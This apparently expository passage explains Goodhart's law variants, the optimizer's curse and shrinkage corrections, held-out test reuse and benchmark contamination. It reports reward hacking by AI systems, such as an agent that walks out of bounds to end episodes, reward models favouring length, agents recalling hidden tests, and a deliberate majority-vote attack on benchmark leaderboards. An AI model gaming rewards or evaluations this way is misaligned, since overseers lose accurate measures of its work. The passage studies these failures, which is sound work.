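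So a goal that falls as the proxy rises is a sign of extremal failure. Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret their experiments with language models. They trained small reward models to predict which of two answers would score higher with a larger reward model, which they used in place of human judges. They then optimised a language model's answers to raise a small model's score. The larger model's score rose at first and later fell. In the shrinkage formula k is always positive, so normally distributed noise alone can't cause a fall. Either the noise had a different distribution or another variant was at work. Gao and colleagues think the failure was mostly extremal, because optimisation pushed the answers away from the kind that the small models had trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length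 when it no longer helps.

A Bayes estimate would solve this in principle, but only if it included the possibility of the break before anyone had seen it. *Embedded Agency* instead discusses quantilization, which means choosing at random from the best fraction f of a set of options that we trust on average. If the average overestimate across the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error lies among the top options. If the funder overestimates groups by at most one question on average, picking at random from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to ten questions. Picking from the top hundredth limits it to 100, which is too high to offer any protection.

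The method depends on knowing which set of options to trust and how large c is, and it isn't clear how anyone would find out. Reducing f also tends to make the results look better and better until they suddenly collapse. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim gives the simpler advice to avoid moving too far too quickly and to get an outside check before entering a range with no data. For the funder, this would mean rechecking some answers from groups that report 20 before encouraging anyone to report 40.

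### Causal: raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal

So far the funder has only chosen among groups without changing them. In the causal variant, it intervenes to raise the count, and the intervention breaks the link between the count and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone can intervene.

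The funder could intervene on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. Suppose good statisticians help a group both settle questions and write reports that look conclusive, so the funder sends an excellent statistician to every group. Groups may now settle more questions, as the funder wanted. But G and M were correlated because some groups had better statisticians than others, and the policy removes that difference. If G and M each equal statistical skill, with a variance of eight, plus an independent error with a variance of one, their correlation is 0.89. It falls to zero when every group has the same skill. The funder then can't use the count to pick out the good groups next year.

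Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, after which the students' scores on two tests are less correlated than before. They add that the overall outcome isn't necessarily worse.

Or the funder could intervene on an intermediary between the goal and the proxy. Settled questions lead to manuscripts, and manuscripts lead to reports. If the funder pays for professional writers so that every group produces 20 manuscripts a year, the number of reports goes up, but the groups don't settle any more questions. M and G are now independent, because the number of manuscripts no longer depends on what the group found out.

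The most direct intervention is to change the proxy. The funder could announce that it will treat any question with a published paper as settled. The count of settled questions would rise immediately, just as grades rise if a teacher changes the marks in the register. If the funder reclassifies only some of the questions, the count becomes less informative but still has some use.

All of this can happen even if the funder read its old data correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then builds so many that they slow the wind. But a wrong idea about causes doesn't produce a causal failure if the funder only selects. A funder that doesn't realise that manuscripts come between answers and reports will just find the count noisier than expected, because some groups write faster than others, and this makes the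 regressional effect worse. If an overlooked cause has a very uneven effect, the failure may be extremal instead.

One way to avoid causal failure is to select among existing options instead of intervening on them. Someone who picks an algorithm by its performance on test inputs doesn't change how the algorithm works, so causal failure can't occur. But a funder who wants more knowledge than its current groups can produce will have to intervene.

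Garrabrant also suggested using statistical methods to work out the causal structure and confirm that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy. Manheim later objected that this is much harder than it sounds. Even randomised trials don't fully reveal how causes combine unless someone tests every combination, and ten yes-or-no changes alone have 1,024 combinations. His example is a campaign to protect crops by killing the birds that eat them, which overlooks that the birds also eat insects. He argues that making only small changes doesn't solve the problem either, because people use the same faulty model to judge whether a change is small. He expects such mistakes to appear after an AI system is in full use, because systems are usually tested in simple settings where the causes are well understood.

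Manheim also calls causal inference computationally intractable, but his practical objection doesn't depend on that claim. When a reader challenged the claim, he replied that computational complexity isn't his field.

### Adversarial: somebody else is optimising too

The groups, and other people around them, have their own goals and can use the count to pursue them once they know what the funder counts. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases in which the funder offers an incentive from cases in which it doesn't.

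Without an incentive, another agent can still take advantage of a choice that it knows the funder is going to make. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this with Campbell's law, and their model uses two equations:

M(funder) = G(funder) + X

M(agent) = G(agent) × X

X is whatever affects the count apart from the funder's goal. Suppose X and the agent's goal are independent and both centre on zero. If the agent favours cases in which their product is high, it gets cases where both are high and cases where both are low, so on average it gains nothing. But the funder then keeps only the cases with a high count, which tend to have a high X, and in those cases the agent's goal is high too.

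For example, let X be how easy a group's questions are. A drug company wants more research on its own products, and it knows that the funder will soon drop the groups with the lowest counts. Without paying anyone or tampering with the counts, the company suggests easy questions to groups that study its products and hard ones to groups that study its rivals' products. The number of groups studying its products stays the same until the funder makes its cut, when most of the groups that lose their money are those studying the rivals' products.

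Incentives lead to what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored, often because it had never varied before. If the funder pays a bonus for each settled question, a group could publish a doubt in the spring and settle it in the autumn. Before the bonus, the supply of open questions depended on what people really disagreed about, so the funder had no reason to think about it.

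In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects. A group that gets a bonus might analyse the same data in 20 ways and report the version that looks most conclusive, which increases the noise in the count, as in the regressional variant. Or the group might move into an area where a single experiment produces dozens of small answers, which would be an extremal failure. The mechanism is statistical, but it occurs because the group is trying to raise its count.

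*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws another distinction, between agents that put their effort into whatever the evaluator measures and agents that make the evaluation itself less effective. For example, a group may skip the parts of the work that aren't measured, or it might write reports so long and technical that the funder's reviewers can't judge them. Measuring more aspects of the work should help against skipping, but may not help if the group is also making each aspect harder to assess. The paper's account of degraded evaluation is an unproven conjecture.

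The sign of adversarial failure is that behaviour changes when people learn about the proxy or about the reward. Manheim recommends asking in advance how people would game a proposed metric, and lists several ways of making that harder:

- The funder can keep the metric secret. This works best once, because people infer what counts from who gets rewarded.
- It can choose the metric, or the weights on its parts, after the work is finished. Groups may see this as unfair, and whoever chooses has an opportunity to favour friends.
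- It can set the weights at random. Gaming then pays less, but the incentives also fit the goal less well.
- It can use several metrics. This fails if one trick works on all of them, just as testing more subjects is no use if students cheat in every test.

Garrabrant thought that secrecy might work against ordinary people but probably not against an agent much smarter than its judge. He also thought that nobody understood the general problem well.

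### How to tell which one it is

If the funder discovers that only 60% of the answers from its top groups hold up, any of the four variants could explain it. Rechecking a random sample of answers from several kinds of group and comparing the results can help tell the variants apart. The table lists four comparisons.

| Groups to compare | Result | Likely variant |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with high and average counts, without any help or bonus | The high groups have settled more, but not by as much as they reported | Regressional |
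| Groups with the very highest counts and groups just below them, again without help or bonus | The highest groups have settled no more than the others, or fewer | Extremal |
| Groups that the funder helped, chosen by lot, and groups that it left alone | The help raised the count but not the number settled; in the other groups the count is still a good guide | Causal |
| Groups that know the count matters and groups that don't | The count became a worse guide only where people knew | Adversarial |

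The third comparison works because a causal failure disappears when the funder selects cases instead of intervening. Groups that had high counts before the funder hired any writers got them without that help, so their answers should hold up about as well as they always did. If those answers fail too, the writers aren't the cause. The funder should choose at random which groups to help. Groups picked for their low counts will probably do better the next year anyway, as their bad luck ends, and the funder could easily mistake that improvement for the effect of its help.

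A normal cobra effect can look like a causal failure because it also disappears when the funder selects old cases. It too comes from an intervention, though the group is the one intervening. To tell them apart, the funder could give some groups writers without mentioning the count, and tell others about a bonus without giving them any help. The failure is causal if only the groups with writers go wrong, and adversarial if only the groups with the bonus do. The second comparison isn't conclusive either, because heavy-tailed noise can also make the goal fall at the top.

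Rechecking is expensive, and a small sample can only reveal large differences. With 30 answers from each kind of group, the funder can usually tell a success rate of 90% from one of 60%, because the gap is nearly three times its standard error. It can't reliably tell 90% from 80%, because that gap is only about one standard error.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. So a proxy that passes every test under weak optimisation may still fail under stronger optimisation. An extremal failure may not show until the proxy reaches the range where its relation to the goal breaks down, and an adversary has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. The funder would therefore have to repeat the comparisons each time it raises the bonus or the threshold.

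How the funder can still use the count depends on the type of failure. If the failure is only regressional and the groups are about equally noisy, the funder can keep choosing the groups with the highest counts, as long as it doesn't take the counts at face value. If the failure is extremal, the groups with the highest counts are bad choices, though the count may still be a good guide among ordinary groups. If the failure is causal, the funder should stop trying to raise the count, but it may still be able to use the count to choose among groups it hasn't interfered with. If the failure is adversarial, the funder can't trust the counts or the ranking, because the top groups may be the best at gaming the count.

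### Disputes over the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* gives the most detailed criticism. It argues that the adversarial class is too broad to be useful, that regressional effects aren't what Goodhart's law is about, and that the classes mix statistical definitions with one that refers to agents.

The most substantial objection concerns regressional effects. If taller people are better at basketball on average, a coach who picks by height alone will miss the best player, but only because height was never a perfect measure. Height is no worse a measure among tall people than it was before. Calling this Goodhart's law would reduce the law to the obvious statement that we can't perfectly optimise what we can't perfectly measure. The critic would rather keep the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error.

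Whether that is right depends on which statistical relation we mean. In the example where G and the noise have equal variances, the correlation between reported and settled questions is 0.71 across all the groups, but only 0.38 among the tenth with the highest reported counts. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relation between proxy and goal, so this drop is at least a partial one. But at every count, one more reported question still goes with half a settled question more on average. The critic mentions that correlations shrink like this, but doubts that this is what Garrabrant meant. For practical purposes the regressional variant belongs in the list, because someone who sees a disappointing result has to rule it out before looking for anything worse.

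The critic later accepted that the adversarial class is worth having but wanted to divide it further. One proposed division separates cases where the wrong outcome gets the best score from cases where the right outcome does but the steps towards it are badly rewarded. In one case, an agent being trained to navigate a room learnt to walk straight out of bounds, because ending the episode carried no penalty while staying in the room mostly brought penalties.

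Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said this class was less clear than the others and needed more work, some of which he had since done. His *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists five ways in which several agents can go wrong together. They may steer a system off course by accident, fail to coordinate, work against one another, fake or filter the information another agent relies on, or take over another agent's goal or hack it directly. He argues that each is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. Some can happen among peers who mean no harm. For example, if every group in a field reports quickly because it fears that the others will report first, all of them may check less than they would like.

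This also partly answers the objection about mixed definitions. The regressional, extremal and causal variants describe how the relation breaks, while "adversarial" describes who broke it and why. One failure can therefore belong to two classes, as when a group's search for conclusive-looking analyses makes the noise worse. The critic came to accept the mixture as probably the best anyone can do, since no single formalism seems to cover every case. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) avoids the question of intent by treating reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, the component that scores the work, rather than of the AI agents doing the research.

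*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a single mechanism. It argues that whenever people or natural processes reward or select by an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes the proxy worse. It calls this proxy failure and applies it to neuroscience, economics and ecology, while noting that the failure is often only partial. A single mechanism may explain why such problems turn up in so many fields, but it is less useful to a funder deciding whether to shrink its estimates, stop hiring writers or keep its metric secret.

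A later typology, Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It sorts failures by what the decision-maker got wrong. In an error of structure, an arrow is missing or points the wrong way. Drug developers may have made this mistake by targeting protein plaques in Alzheimer's disease, which could be a symptom rather than a cause. In an error of function, the arrows are right but the size or shape of an effect is wrong. In an error of randomness, the decision-maker misjudges the random variation, for instance by assuming very severe accidents are rarer than they are.

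Each of the three errors can arise for one of three reasons, which gives nine combinations. The decision-maker may have learnt something false, something true that later went out of date, or something true that their own action made false. In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart is a case in which the world changed between learning and acting. Regressional Goodhart fits less neatly. Mateusz interprets it as the intervention affecting the measurement directly, as well as through the goal.

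His definition of failure is also narrower. The result must fall short of what the decision-maker expected, and learning this must make them wish they had acted differently. A funder who picked the group with 20 reports and got 15 settled questions would be disappointed, but would pick the same group again, so by this definition nothing failed. The typology explicitly separates a bad estimate from a bad choice, which the four variants do only implicitly. But Mateusz assumes that people first learn by observing and only then intervene. A researcher who runs experiments learns and intervenes at the same time, and he leaves that harder case for later work.

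## Choose with one measure and estimate with another

Suppose a laboratory measures 20 compounds that all have a true effect of zero, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest score will be 1.87 on average. Choosing the compound with that score does no harm, because no other compound is better. But anyone who uses the score to estimate the compound's effect will believe in an effect that doesn't exist. If putting a compound into production costs as much as one unit of effect is worth, a laboratory that relies on the score will almost always pay to produce a compound that has no effect.

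Now suppose 100 compounds really do differ, with true effects that also have a standard deviation of one. The scores then have a variance of two, and the highest averages 3.55. Half of that variance comes from real differences, so by the shrinkage formula the winner's true effect averages half its score, or about 1.77. The largest true effect among the 100 compounds averages about 2.51, but the laboratory can't tell which compound has it. A compound picked at random would have a true effect of zero on average. Picking by score therefore gets about 70% of the largest possible gain, even though the winning score is on average twice the winner's true effect.

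### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if someone repeated the measurement many times. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in one line. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value, and let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then:

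V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than w's. The last expression averages to zero because the estimate for b is unbiased, so the average overestimate of the winner can't be negative. The proof works for any noise distribution that keeps the estimates unbiased.

The overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. When the options are equally good and the noise is normal, Smith and Winkler give the average overestimate as 0.56 standard deviations of the noise for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives around two standard deviations for 30 options.

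The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it will usually be chosen on merit, and luck will matter less. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and their 2007 correction fixed a programming error that had made the overestimates look too small. When the values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the decision-maker chooses the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When they are two standard deviations apart, the corrected figures are 92% and 0.21.

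The problem is also smaller when all the candidates share the same error. If the laboratory's instrument reads high for every compound one day, that error doesn't favour any of them. The winner's score will still be wrong, but selecting it didn't cause that error.

An overestimate that does not harm the choice itself can still distort a larger decision that depends on it. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a decision tree in which someone will face one of several situations and pick the better of two options in each. If they value the tree by adding up the winning estimates, they will overvalue it and may take on a project they should have declined.

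### Three quantities that people confuse

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, point out that "winner's curse" has meant different things to different writers. They separate three quantities:

error about the chosen option = its estimate − its true value

error relative to the best option = the chosen option's estimate − the best option's true value

regret = the best option's true value − the chosen option's true value

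Regret is the simple regret of the bandit problem. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an identity:

error about the chosen option − error relative to the best option = regret

For the 100 compounds, the regret is 1.77 − 1.04 = 0.73. If the laboratory shrinks the winning score to 1.77, the estimate is on average correct for the chosen compound but 0.73 too low for the best one. A correction can bring both average errors to zero only if the regret is zero.

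Which error matters depends on what the laboratory will do next. If it will produce the winning compound and needs to forecast the benefit, the error on that compound matters. If it will keep running experiments and wants to know how good the best compound is, the error relative to the best matters. If it only wants to end up with a good compound, regret matters, and it doesn't need an accurate estimate.

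### Ways to correct the estimate

The most direct correction is sample splitting. The experimenter divides the data at random into two halves, uses one half to pick the best option and the other to estimate that option's value. Luck in the first half can't affect the second, so the estimate is unbiased for the option chosen. The drawback is that each step has only half the data.

Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss. The experimenter also chooses on the second half and estimates on the first, then averages the two estimates. When the options are close, the two halves may produce different winners, and the average is then a better estimate of the selection procedure's performance than of either winner's.

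Experimenters can also use the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the original data, picks a winner in each and measures how much the selection inflates the winner's score. They then subtract that amount from the original estimate. Alternatively, they can shrink the estimate towards the average, the usual remedy for regressional noise.

Berman and colleagues compared these and other methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people, repeating each 20,000 times. They expressed the true difference between the treatments in standard deviations of people's individual outcomes. In the table below, each number is the average for the uncorrected estimate with 50 people on each treatment, in the same units. The correction that did best is in brackets.

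| True difference | Error about the chosen treatment | Error relative to the best treatment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 (cross-fitting) | 0.080 (cross-fitting) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 (cross-fitting) | 0.017 (bootstrap) | 0.032 (no correction) |
| 0.5 | 0.004 (cross-fitting) | under 0.001 (bootstrap) | 0.003 (no correction) |
| 0.8 | under 0.001 (no correction) | under 0.001 (no correction) | under 0.001 (no correction) |

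When the difference between the treatments is large, almost all experimenters pick the right one and there is little bias. When there is no difference, the bias is at its largest, but regret is zero whichever treatment the experimenter picks. A small difference causes the most trouble, because the experimenter may both pick the wrong treatment and overrate it.

The uncorrected estimate is best for regret because regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, and splitting the sample makes the wrong pick more likely. With a difference of 0.2 and 50 people on each treatment, the risk of a wrong pick is 16% using all the data and 24% using half. With a difference of 0.5, the risk rises from 0.6% to 3.9%. Bootstrap corrections don't change the choice, so they don't affect regret. Shrinkage had little chance to improve the choice in these simulations because the two groups were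 the same size. It can help when some options are measured more precisely than others, as with the research group that repeated its experiments.

Removing bias can also make an estimate less useful. Cross-fitting did well on average error but worse on mean squared error, which also depends on how widely the estimates scatter. Berman and colleagues warn that a company testing a new design against a well-tested old one may correct the new design's score and then find the result too uncertain to justify switching.

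They repeated the comparison with settings based on real experiments from Optimizely, a platform for testing websites, where about 82% of the treatments had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of treatments rose to ten. Choosing by the raw averages had the lowest regret throughout.

### Shrinkage at Meta

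Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a better check than a simulation, because the company had repeated some of its experiments on new samples. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* measures how far the original estimates from 167 of these experiments were from the second results. The experiments were A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on random groups, and each had about 940 experimental units, some of them clusters of users or advertisers.

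| Estimate | Average distance from the repeat result (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.280 |
| Same shrinkage rule for every experiment | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

The ordinary rule reduced the average error by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The improvement relative to the true effects is probably larger, because the repeat results are also noisy and no correction to the first estimate can remove the error that this noise adds.

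The hybrid rule shrinks extreme results less than the ordinary rule does. Suppose the noise and the real effects both have a variance of one. The ordinary rule halves every estimate, so a result of 1 becomes 0.5 and a result of 6 becomes 3. But noise alone would almost never produce a 6, and a real effect of 6 is just as implausible under the assumed range of effects, so that range is probably wrong. The hybrid rule assumes a wider range when an estimate is large. It reduces the 1 to about 0.33 but the 6 only to about 5.4. In simulations where a few true effects were very large, the ordinary rule could do worse than no correction, while the hybrid rule still helped.

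Shrinkage improved the estimates much more than the uncertainty ranges. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that the ordinary 90% intervals covered 92% of the repeat results, and the intervals from both kinds of shrinkage covered 91%. So the ordinary intervals were already wide enough in this collection.

Whether shrinkage is enough also depends on how people chose the results. Mudd and colleagues show that shrunken estimates need no further adjustment when a company tests many different changes, launches those that pass a threshold and wants to know the effect of each. The estimates do need further adjustment when the company tests a single change several times and looks only at the tests that passed. The failed tests are also evidence about that change, so leaving them out biases the estimate even after careful shrinkage.

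The laboratory with 100 compounds can more simply measure the winner again. The new measurement is unbiased and takes a hundredth of the work of the original screening. But the laboratory must accept the result. If it remeasures the runner-up after a disappointing result, then the third compound, and stops when one does well twice, it is selecting on the second measurement too.

### How a held-out test wears out

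Machine-learning researchers routinely face this problem. They train a model on one set of data and score it on a separate, held-out test. The score is unbiased if the model doesn't depend on the test. But researchers look at the score, change the model and try again, so the next model depends on the test even if it was never trained on the test questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits models that guess at random. On new questions, every model will be right half the time. The team could report its highest-scoring model. Or, more cleverly, it could reverse all the answers of any model that scored below 50% and submit a final model that answers each question by a majority vote of all the models.

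| Guessers submitted | Best guesser's score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Each score gives a little information about the test's answers. After the reversals, every guesser is right slightly more than half of the time on this test, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Reporting the best of many guessers also inflates the score, but this is the ordinary winner's curse, and it grows slowly with the number of guessers. The vote inflates the score far more because it combines information from all the earlier scores.

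Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call it adaptive data analysis when the choice of what to test next depends on earlier results from the same data. Their example from statistics is Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that appear to predict an outcome, then fits a model with them to the same data. The model will seem to show that some of the variables are related to the outcome even if none are. An analyst who fixed all the models in advance could correct for their number, but there is no fixed list to count when each model depends on earlier results.

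*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) summarises how many questions a test needs. The number grows with the logarithm of k for k models fixed in advance, but it can grow with the square root of k for k adaptive queries, even if the test's owner uses the best method of protecting the answers. Increasing k from 100 to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

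### A test that people can reuse

Dwork and colleagues designed a way to protect a held-out test, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the test only through a program. The program works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model, or any other calculation that gives a number between 0 and 1 for each example.
2. The program computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
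3. If the two averages are close, the program only confirms this. The analyst already knows the training average, so the reply reveals very little about the test.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, meaning that the model fits accidents of the training data. The program then returns a score with carefully chosen random noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single test example can change the replies much, an analyst can't use them to fit the chance patterns in that particular test. As long as the examples are independent draws from the same population, the number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. Overfitting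 therefore uses up the test much faster than asking about models that hold up.

Short answers give some protection even without noise. If the test's owner has given k yes-or-no replies, the analyst has seen one of at most 2^k possible sequences. Suppose an analysis chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading. After ten replies there are 1,024 possible sequences, so the chance that the next analysis misleads is at most about one in a thousand. After 20 replies the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. But if nearly all the replies are "no problem", far fewer sequences are likely, and the guarantee holds for more replies.

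Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied this to leaderboards, which rank models by their score on a shared test. Their method, called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that their proof uses the length of the record of published scores. Most submissions don't change the best published score, so they reveal little about the test data. For a given accuracy, the test needs to be about as large as if the developers had chosen all their models in advance.

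The Ladder works when there is a single ranking. Many current benchmarks report a separate score for each task and let users choose the weights. A model can then set a record under one weighting but not under others, which means that more submissions reveal information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi proved that the necessary test size grows with the square root of k again even if the number of criteria grows only as fast as the logarithm of k.

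They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, using a version of the majority vote. Each submission was a program that sent every question to one of two language models at random. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with the task scores. On HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same damage.

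### What has happened to real benchmarks

For a long time, the practical evidence was reassuring. Computer-vision researchers spent years tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one (summarised in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

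But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and their accuracy on the new test rose almost linearly with their accuracy on the old one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, much of the apparent progress should have disappeared on the new photographs. Most of it carried over, so the drop more likely came from slight differences between the new photographs and the old ones. The old benchmarks were still good for choosing a model, but their scores could overstate its accuracy on very similar photographs by more than ten percentage points. A later analysis of over 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle also found little serious overfitting from ordinary use of leaderboards.

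Theorists have suggested several reasons why benchmarks last longer than the worst case implies. Blum and Hardt thought that researchers mostly respond to convincing new records, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other explanations. When a question has many possible answers, a score reveals less about the right one. It may also take very little information to describe a successful model to an expert who knows the field but has never seen the test results. In that case the model can't contain much that its developers learnt from the test.

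Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when researchers choose training settings directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and compared this practice with choosing on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, though usually by less than other random variation, such as how they had split the data. The ranking hardly changed as long as every kind of model had this advantage, but giving it to only some made the comparison unfair. They chose from only 30 settings per model, drawn at random in advance, so this is closer to picking the best guesser than to building a vote from earlier scores.

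Rankings are less reliable when models have seen the questions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people had checked, became a standard measure of programming ability. Landgrebe and Smith write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, when top systems were scoring around 80%. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the description or tests of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, probably because the problems and their solutions were public.

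Tests that reject correct work lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. These faults also interact, because a model that remembers the reference solution can pass a test that would reject other correct answers. Near the top of the scale, where most of the unsolved problems are flawed, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorisation. Leading models scored only about 23% on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out. But its problems were longer and harder as well as less likely to have appeared in training data, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much memorisation had helped on the older test.

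The problem goes beyond one test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet had their final training, could reproduce whole questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. The paper also reports signs that AI agents recall hidden tests. In an extreme demonstration, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained versions of BART, an older and much smaller language model, on the test questions. One of them scored 92% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the best model on the public leaderboard had 81%.

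Keeping the questions secret prevents this kind of copying, but it doesn't prevent the winner's curse. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer, so there is no answer key to leak. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. With 20 equally good variants, the published one would be overrated by 1.87 standard errors on average, even if nobody had learnt how to please the voters.

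### How often to consult a test, and when to replace it

No single limit suits every test, but a team can set one in advance from the size of the test and the error it can tolerate. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Keep two tests.** Use a working test for everyday choices and expect its scores to become inflated. Lock away a final test for estimating the result. Choose on as much data as possible, since a smaller working test means more wrong choices.

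2. **Decide what error would matter.** Suppose the team would make a different decision if the score were three points lower. A test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions already has a margin of error of about three points, so a team that needs more precision needs more questions.

3. **Set a limit on exact scores.** In the majority-vote example, the inflation is roughly 32 points × √(k/n) for k scores and n questions, as long as k is much smaller than n. To keep it under three points, the team can see about nine exact scores on a test of 1,000 questions, or about 90 on a test of 10,000. This is a cautious limit, because ordinary development extracts much less from each score. If the team fixes all its models before seeing any score, the larger test can rank a million random guessers and overrate the best by only about 2.4 points.

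4. **Reveal as little as the decision needs.** A pass or fail, or a score only when a model clearly beats the record, makes the test last longer than exact scores do. A breakdown by task uses it up faster, so the team should take its breakdowns from the working test.

5. **Record every consultation.** The count should include failed attempts, private variants and scores that somebody glanced at without reporting. When several teams share a test and read one another's results, their consultations count together.

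6. **Check the working test against new questions.** Write them in the same way as the old ones, and score several models on both, including some whose developers never used the old test. If all the models drop by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder, and the old test can still rank models. If the models tuned on the old test drop further, its scores are inflated. With 1,000 questions in each set, a drop of less than about four points could be chance.

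7. **Replace the test when its limit runs out or the ranking changes.** Replace it sooner if models can reproduce its answers, or if most of the remaining failures turn out to be mistakes in the questions. Until a new one is ready, give no credit for leaked questions and report how many there were.

8. **Open the final test once and report the result.** If the score is disappointing and the team goes back to improve the model, the final test has become a working test, and the next estimate needs questions that nobody on the team has used.

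## Decide how hard to optimise the proxy

A team can use a locked test to measure how good its chosen model is, but not to decide how many models to try before choosing or how long to keep training one. Optimising the proxy harder may improve performance on the goal, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. It usually also makes the proxy a worse guide to the remaining options, and this can happen while performance on the goal is still improving.

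### When the noise is normal

The table shows what happens if the funder in the earlier example keeps only the groups with the highest counts. The noise is independent and normal, and it varies as much as the goal.

| Groups kept | Average goal (standard deviations above normal) | Correlation within the groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 50% | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.38 |
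| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.22 |

The top 1% are very good groups, and a stricter cut finds even better ones. But the count is a poor guide to which of them is best. Their counts have less than a third of the spread found across the whole field, while groups with the same count still differ in quality as much as ever. As a result, the count accounts for about 9% of the variation in the goal within the top 1%, compared with half across the whole field. The group with the higher count is the better one 75% of the time when the funder compares two groups from the whole field, and about 59% of the time when both come from the top 1%.

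A funder that only wants good groups has no reason to stop here. The loss of information matters if the funder wants to learn something, such as which group's methods to copy, or to check the count itself. A funder that rechecks only the groups it supports will find a weak correlation and may drop a measure that is still useful for choosing groups. To avoid this, it also has to recheck some groups picked at random from the whole field.

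### Why the tails of the noise decide the outcome

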